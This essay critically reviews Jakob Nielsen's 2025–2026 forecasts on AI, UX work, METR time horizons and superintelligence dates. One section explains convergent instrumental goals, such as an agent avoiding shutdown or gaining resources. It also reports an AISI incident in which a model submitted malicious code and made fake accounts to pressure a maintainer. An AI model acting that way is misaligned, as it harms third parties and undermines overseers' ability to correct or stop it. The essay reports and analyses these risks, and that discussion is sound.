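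Nielsen also took a more general argument that people would still have jobs from the writer Maxwell Tabarrok. In Nielsen's retelling, the number of workers with above-average intelligence grew from 0.3 billion in 1800 to 1.8 billion today, yet people of below-average intelligence kept their jobs and now earn far more than their predecessors did. The comparison leaves out cost. Clever people are scarce, expect to be paid and have better options than simple work, while a company can run another copy of an AI whenever that is cheaper than hiring someone.

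### Could AI replace user testing?

A week after *No More User Interface?*, Nielsen (2025) wrote about user testing in *The Usability Scaling Law*. In user testing, researchers watch people try a product and note where they get stuck. Nielsen suggested that an AI trained on enough of this research could predict the problems without a test. He was unusually hesitant and wrote that he didn't know whether such a law would hold.

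Nielsen modeled his argument on the scaling laws for AI, with 100 times as much data for each generation. He started with his ten heuristics. Published guidelines and design patterns now number nearly 100,000, about 10,000 times as many, or two generations. He compared this to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-3, except that nobody has put all the knowledge into one system. Most of what researchers learn is never published, and he guessed that everything they have ever learned might be a million times the published total, enough for three more generations. To recover some of it, AI would watch recordings of user tests in which people had marked each hesitation and error. A person becomes very good at this kind of observation after 200 to 300 sessions. Nielsen thought AI would need about 100,000 hours of recordings, and that the whole project could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

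He estimated that prediction could, at the time, get a design about a third of the way to high quality, and that the rest had to come from observing users. He expected prediction to supply two-thirds or even 80% by 2035, and about 90% by 2045. He doubted that observation's share would fall below 10% within the next 40 years, because new technology and specialized work would keep producing behavior the AI had not seen.

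None of this is a law yet, because Nielsen offered no measurement of how much better 100,000 guidelines predict usability than ten do. The forecast also fits badly with his others, since he expected AI in 2035 to judge websites, mobile apps and business software, yet by August he thought people would have largely stopped using those by about 2030. A superintelligence that arrives in 2030 should beat every user researcher, but it is defensible to say that a fifth to a third of design quality would still depend on observation five years later. Even a very intelligent system can't know how nurses on a particular ward use a form until someone, or some AI, has watched them. By December 2025, though, Nielsen expected AI to replace most user testing after only "a few more years".

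In October Nielsen asked researchers to collect the missing data. He proposed building a prototype and keeping it off the internet so that it couldn't end up in any model's training data. At least ten experts would look for its usability problems, and tests with at least 20 users would show which problems were real. Each year for at least three years, the researchers would give the best AI available the same prototype to evaluate and score it on whether its findings were valid, whether it could tell serious problems from minor ones, and how many false alarms it raised.

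Nielsen guessed that AI would improve quickly in interviews and other language-based work, at a medium pace in turning known problems into better designs, and slowly in imitating user behavior in detail. He offered to check his guesses in 2030 and said he would be pleased to get four out of five right. But he didn't define "fast" or "slow", so the scoring will be partly subjective.

### Students who graduate in 2030

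In the October article, Nielsen also discussed students who start an undergraduate degree in 2026 and will graduate in 2030, the year he forecast for superintelligence. He called it "guaranteed" that most of what universities now teach would be completely irrelevant by then, but admitted in the same sentence that nobody can say for sure what the world, or human work in it, will be like then.

The guarantee depends on the 2030 date being right, and it conflicts with his own experience. Two months later, Nielsen reported that his usability heuristics and the older psychology of perception had become more important in 2025, because AI tools were producing attractive interfaces that people couldn't use. A course on those principles would have stayed useful, unlike one on a particular design program. In the October article itself, he still wanted universities to teach "higher-level strategic thinking",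 which he called uniquely human, but that is hard to reconcile with a machine smarter than any living person.

### How Nielsen scored his 2025 predictions

On 22 December 2025 Nielsen graded six UX predictions he had made in January. He rated two as right, one as mostly right and three as more right than wrong. For example, he had predicted that AI would work alongside UX staff instead of replacing them. A survey by the company User Interviews found that 80% of researchers used AI in 2025, while 91% worried about its accuracy. He admitted he had not foreseen how many entry-level jobs would disappear because AI was cheaper than a trainee.

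Nielsen graded his own predictions, and those as broad as flatter organizations and lifelong learning were unlikely to fail outright. His account also shows no sign of interfaces disappearing. In 2025, AI helped people without design training produce a large number of new ones.

Nielsen attributed his good score to 42 years in the field. He wrote that if he had made specific predictions about AI, he would probably have got many of them wrong. For example, he would have bet on "anybody but Google" to have the best image generator by the end of 2025, and Google had it. His experience with users is relevant to whether travelers will let an agent book their flights, but much less relevant to his specific AI prediction that superintelligence will arrive in 2030.

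## 2026: AGI moves to 2035 while superintelligence stays at 2030

On 13 January 2026 Nielsen moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2035 and left superintelligence at about 2030. He moved the AGI date because he had changed his definition to Chollet's standard, under which a system must learn unfamiliar things from very little experience. He had not lost confidence in AI, and his first prediction in the same article was that it would improve faster than before.

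Under the older definition, which compares machines with average workers, an affordable superintelligence is also AGI, so his forecast can be read as predicting AGI by 2030 at the latest. He didn't say whether he still expected AGI of that kind in 2027. He still expected rapid progress, predicting that by the end of 2027 AI would do two months of human work in perhaps an hour, for roughly $100 of computing, and that companies would feel intense pressure to rebuild nearly all their work around it.

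### From five hours to a hundred years

These figures extend a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in a set, then calculates an AI's time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds on its own half the time. Nielsen wrote that time horizons had grown from 3 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 1.5 hours in early 2025 and nearly 5 hours late that year, and that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four.

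His forecast keeps the four-month doubling time until 2030. Starting from 4.9 hours at the end of 2025, the arithmetic runs as follows:

1. One year contains three doublings, which multiply the horizon by eight. That gives 39 hours at the end of 2026, about a working week.
2. Another year multiplies it by eight again, to 314 hours. That is eight 40-hour weeks, or about two months of work, at the end of 2027.
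3. Five years contain 15 doublings, a factor of 32,768. The horizon at the end of 2030 is then about 160,000 hours, which is 80 years of work at 2,000 hours a year and 100 years at 1,600.

Nielsen's example of a 100-year task was a mid-budget Bollywood film, which now costs about $9 million. He expected AI to make one in less than a day.

The 2030 figure is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Nielsen's "four months" therefore rounds the 2025 figure down slightly. Each row of the table starts from 4.9 hours, with a year counted as 2,000 working hours.

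| Doubling time | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 16 hours | 1.4 weeks | 1 year |
| 135 days | 32 hours | 5 weeks | 29 years |
| 4 months (Nielsen) | 39 hours | 8 weeks | 80 years |
| 3.6 months | 49 hours | 12 weeks | 255 years |

Changing the doubling time by two weeks changes the result for 2030 almost threefold. At the long-run rate, AI in 2030 could do a job that takes one person a year, which would be remarkable, but most films take more work than that.

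AI also fails about half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. To illustrate a task that takes a person half a workday, Nielsen had Google's image generator turn part of his article into an infographic. He paid $0.48 for 16 versions and picked the best two. About half had errors too serious to publish. Looking over 16 infographics takes a few minutes, but watching 16 two-hour films takes most of a working week, and a first reading may not reveal the mistakes in a contract or a large program.

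Nielsen also changed the unit. METR's figures describe how long one expert would need for one task, but he switched to a team's combined hours because nobody spends a century on a single project. Large teams spend much of their time on coordination, as he had stressed in 2024, so a film that takes 100 person-years may be an easier job than one that would keep a single expert busy for 100 years. That helps his forecast, but it also means METR's trend no longer measures quite what he is predicting.

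### How METR's later figures compare

Nielsen's forecast of 39 hours was bold for January. One day after his article, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with only about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought she had been much too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after the model with the five-hour horizon, had reached about 12 hours. In his mid-year review, *2026 AI and UX Predictions*, Nielsen (2026) cited a March figure of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. His curve doesn't reach 16 hours until late July.

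In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Nielsen's curve gives 31 hours for the same date. If the horizon keeps doubling at METR's rate, it will pass 39 hours in mid-January 2027, a few weeks after his deadline.

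The figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show that the forecast was close. Going from 16 hours in March to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of more than ten months, three times as long as the one METR reports. Progress didn't slow down that much. The new tasks are harder, so the same model can get a shorter horizon on them.

The spring figures are also very rough. Only five of the 228 tasks in the older set took people 16 hours or more, and Cotra notes that human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours, just above the earlier model's five hours, to 66 hours, well past Nielsen's 39-hour target for December.

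METR's tasks are mostly about software, while Nielsen wanted to predict work in general. His examples of a one-week job were a complex business contract, a ten-page comic and a quick usability study. In July he wrote that no leading model was yet doing 39-hour jobs by itself across ordinary office work, though he still thought one probably would by December. METR's 27-hour result supports his forecast for programming but is little evidence about other kinds of work, such as drawing the comic.

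### Would AGI really take another five years?

Nielsen wrote that once superintelligence arrives, AGI in Chollet's sense "will follow shortly", because inventing better AI is one of the tasks at which AI will then surpass everyone. He suggested that the time horizon could double every month, which he translated into a 4,000-fold improvement each year (twelve doublings make 4,096). This would require only that progress become four times as fast as it was in January 2026.

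Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a five-year wait. At one doubling a month, AI would repeat the 33,000-fold gain he expected between 2025 and 2030 in just 15 months. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2030, AI would complete that gain by spring 2032. By the end of 2035, the horizon would have grown by a factor of a billion billion.

His film forecast doesn't use the faster rate either. He thought a $200 million Hollywood production might have to wait until 2032. It costs about 22 times as much as the Bollywood film, a gap of four and a half doublings, which would take a year and a half at four months each. At one doubling a month, AI would reach that level by May 2031.

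There is still a case for a gap. The time horizon measures task length, so a system could become able to do very long tasks of familiar kinds without learning new kinds any faster. Efficient learning may require a research idea that nobody has had yet. Nielsen gave only a "maybe" to a new way of scaling AI in 2026, since nobody can schedule a breakthrough. He did mention rumors that Google DeepMind was working on systems that keep learning after their initial training.

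*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats superintelligence as the stage after AGI, the reverse of Nielsen's order. It also discusses obstacles that could explain a delay. Nielsen described two of them in a comic-book version with the same title, which he published in June. Systems trained mainly on human concepts may struggle to form new ones from raw data, and even very fast digital researchers have to wait for physical experiments.

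These obstacles make a five-year gap possible, but they would also slow the 4,000-fold improvement, so the two predictions are hard to reconcile. He did hedge, writing that AGI "may not occur until 2035". The date fits with "shortly" if he meant it as a cautious outer limit, but as a best estimate it looks several years too late for the rest of his argument.

### The grades he gave himself in July

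On 2 July, Nielsen scored each of his 18 predictions for 2026 by the percentage that had come true. With half the year gone, 50% meant that a prediction was on schedule to reach 100% in December. He gave 68% to accelerating change, 48% to the prediction that there would be no AGI, and 47% to generative UI, in which AI builds an interface on the spot for one user and one purpose.

Nielsen gave "no AGI" a grade of 48%. He considered the prediction entirely correct so far, which would have earned 50%, but took off two points because some experts said that the best models already qualified as AGI, a claim he didn't believe. The grades are not probabilities, so the 48% doesn't mean he saw a roughly even chance of AGI by December. The scale isn't quite consistent, because another negative prediction, that human-made work would not become a luxury product, got 57% even though it could hardly be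 ahead of schedule.

Generative UI was slower because people who use software all day rely on muscle memory, and they do their jobs worse if a button moves each time they open the program. As a compromise, Nielsen now suggested keeping navigation and the undo command in place while AI generates temporary panels around them. This fits poorly with his August 2025 forecast that few traditional interfaces would be left from around 2030, because somebody would still have to design an interface with fixed menus and some generated parts.

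Nielsen gave his predictions an average grade of 63% and concluded that he had been "insufficiently aggressive". He thought that even people who believe in exponential growth predict slower growth when they have to write down a number. The 39-hour forecast is poor evidence for this, since it followed the exponential exactly and METR's November figure was close to it. An average of self-assigned grades can't show whether he was too cautious, particularly when broad predictions such as continued competition between AI companies did best.

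The four developments he admitted missing are more informative. The US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Google turned its search engine into a place to use agents, Apple returned to AI through its operating systems, and Chinese models that anyone can download became an alternative for countries worried about American control. None of these depended on a smarter model. Nielsen concluded that capability is easier to forecast, and that he had paid too little attention to who controls access to it. His 2030 date for superintelligence has the same weakness, because it does not estimate how much governments might slow progress.

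### What people would still do

Nielsen used to think that people would keep three roles once superintelligence arrived: agency, which means deciding what AI should do; judgment, which means choosing the best of what it produces; and persuasion. On 29 June 2026 he dropped judgment from the list. He now expected AI to take it over by 2030, because AI would know more about what works and what makes money. UX Tigers made the same point in an autumn headline, "Taste stops being a unique human advantage".

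He used "persuasion" to mean winning people over in person. He accepted that AI already writes more persuasively than people do and expected it to take over advertising copy. But a designer who wants the head of the company to back an idea still has to make the case face to face, and he thought having a living body gives people an advantage there that no amount of intelligence can replace.

He may be right about that, but it conflicts with his definition of superintelligence. Talking a skeptical boss into a project is an existing task that companies pay people to do. If the best human persuader still beats AI in 2030, AI will not be better than everyone at everything, so superintelligence by his definition will not have arrived.

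He also expected companies to do well with less than 10% of their current staff. He showed no calculation for this cut, which is much larger than his 2024 forecast that a typical software project would shrink from 100 people to 52. To keep total employment steady, the world would need more than ten times as many companies, each with this smaller staff. He had argued earlier that cheaper products lead to more products, and so to work for everyone. But in his 2026 forecast AI also does most of the extra work, so the new companies would mainly need people to make decisions and people to persuade colleagues, and with a tenth of the staff there would be far fewer colleagues to persuade.

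The job figures in his July review are small compared with that forecast. He cited an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that AI was eliminating a net 16,000 US jobs a month, or about 190,000 a year. A Harvard working paper found that entry-level hiring had fallen by roughly 80% since 2023 at companies that adopted generative AI. Nielsen had predicted that companies would respond by bringing back apprenticeships, but by July they mostly hadn't.

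In the same review he described a practical limit on cutting staff. After an agent has worked for 16 hours, somebody has to check everything it produced or take it on trust, and experienced people have little time for checking. He thought this would limit companies' use of agents well before the agents' abilities did. Handing judgment to AI would remove the bottleneck, but the people nominally in charge would then be approving work they could no longer evaluate.

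### Why he expects people to stay in control

Nielsen began his argument about control by contrasting superintelligence with a circus lion. A tamer can command a lion that could easily eat him because he is smarter than the lion, but superintelligent AI, he said, will be smarter than humans.

He therefore turned to evolution for a different advantage. People and lions want to eat, dominate and reproduce because ancestors without those drives left fewer descendants. AI has no such ancestors, so in his view it has no desires and will do what people tell it, however intelligent it becomes.

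Intelligence is separate from ambition, and a machine won't necessarily fear death as an animal does, but it can act to protect itself without that fear. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website running. If someone switches the agent off, the site may go down, so staying on helps with the task. Extra servers and wider access to the company's accounts help too. Nearly any goal gives a capable system similar reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, which is why AI safety researchers call these convergent instrumental goals.

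Nielsen had written about this problem eleven days earlier, in his comic-book post on the DeepMind report. There he listed resource acquisition and self-preservation among the risks covered in the report, and advised designers to build ways to pause an AI without setting off its "self-preservation heuristics". He doesn't mention the problem in his argument about lions and evolution.

Recent evidence also counts against the idea that AI simply does as it is told. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a cybersecurity test in which a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In replays, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.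 The institute reported no resulting damage, and newer models from the same company attacked less often. The incident is evidence that a model can do harm while carrying out a task even when it can recognize the harm, but not that it has a will to survive.

Even if AI obeyed people perfectly, much would depend on which people could give it orders. Nielsen's July review shows this more clearly than his June argument, in which he wrote that "humans" would remain in charge. In the review, three days later, he described how governments and large companies had begun to decide who could use the best models.

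### The newest dates

The titles and summaries of Nielsen's posts from late August to mid-October 2026 announce no new date for AGI or superintelligence. On 25 November, Nielsen (2026), in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, again gave 2030 as the year he expects superintelligence, and added a timetable for his own profession:

- **2026:** AI drafts screens for experts to revise.
- **2027:** It produces variations within a company's existing design system.
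- **2028:** It runs whole user studies.
- **2029:** It predicts usability problems.
- **2030:** It beats people at every UX task with a checkable result.

Nielsen had promised to grade his October 2025 ranking of UX methods in 2030, but he graded it in 2026 and gave himself four out of five. AI interviewers had done well, as he predicted. In one study, 139 interviews run by AI matched 24 run by professionals for depth, at about a fifth of the cost. He had wrongly expected AI to be weaker at design than at analysis. In a test by Kombai, which sells AI design tools, the best models met 99% of the requirements in 160 design briefs, against 98% for human designers. When two models reviewed a recording of one usability session, each found three of the four real problems, but one also reported six that weren't real.

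He replaced his old explanation with the idea that AI masters tasks in order of how easy the results are to check. AI improves just as fast at work that is hard to check, but starts later. This explains why design came early, since anyone can compare a screen with its brief, while finding out whether a usability problem is real requires testing with users.

At least one date in the timetable seems to have slipped. In January Nielsen wrote that by December 2026 AI should be able to carry out every step of a quick usability study, even if it wasn't yet very good at spotting the problems. In November he predicted that AI would carry out whole studies in 2028. He may have had larger studies in mind, or a higher standard.

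Other forecasters were moving their dates earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year. That is close to the forecast Nielsen made in 2024, and three years earlier than his current date for superintelligence.

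Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this is evidence that superintelligence will arrive soon. Progress in other fields may depend on data that someone has to collect in those fields, and METR's findings don't address that. The same doubt applies to Nielsen's 2030 date, and his new theory strengthens it. If AI starts late on work that is hard to check, it may still be catching up on some of that work in 2030, and his definition of superintelligence allows no exceptions.
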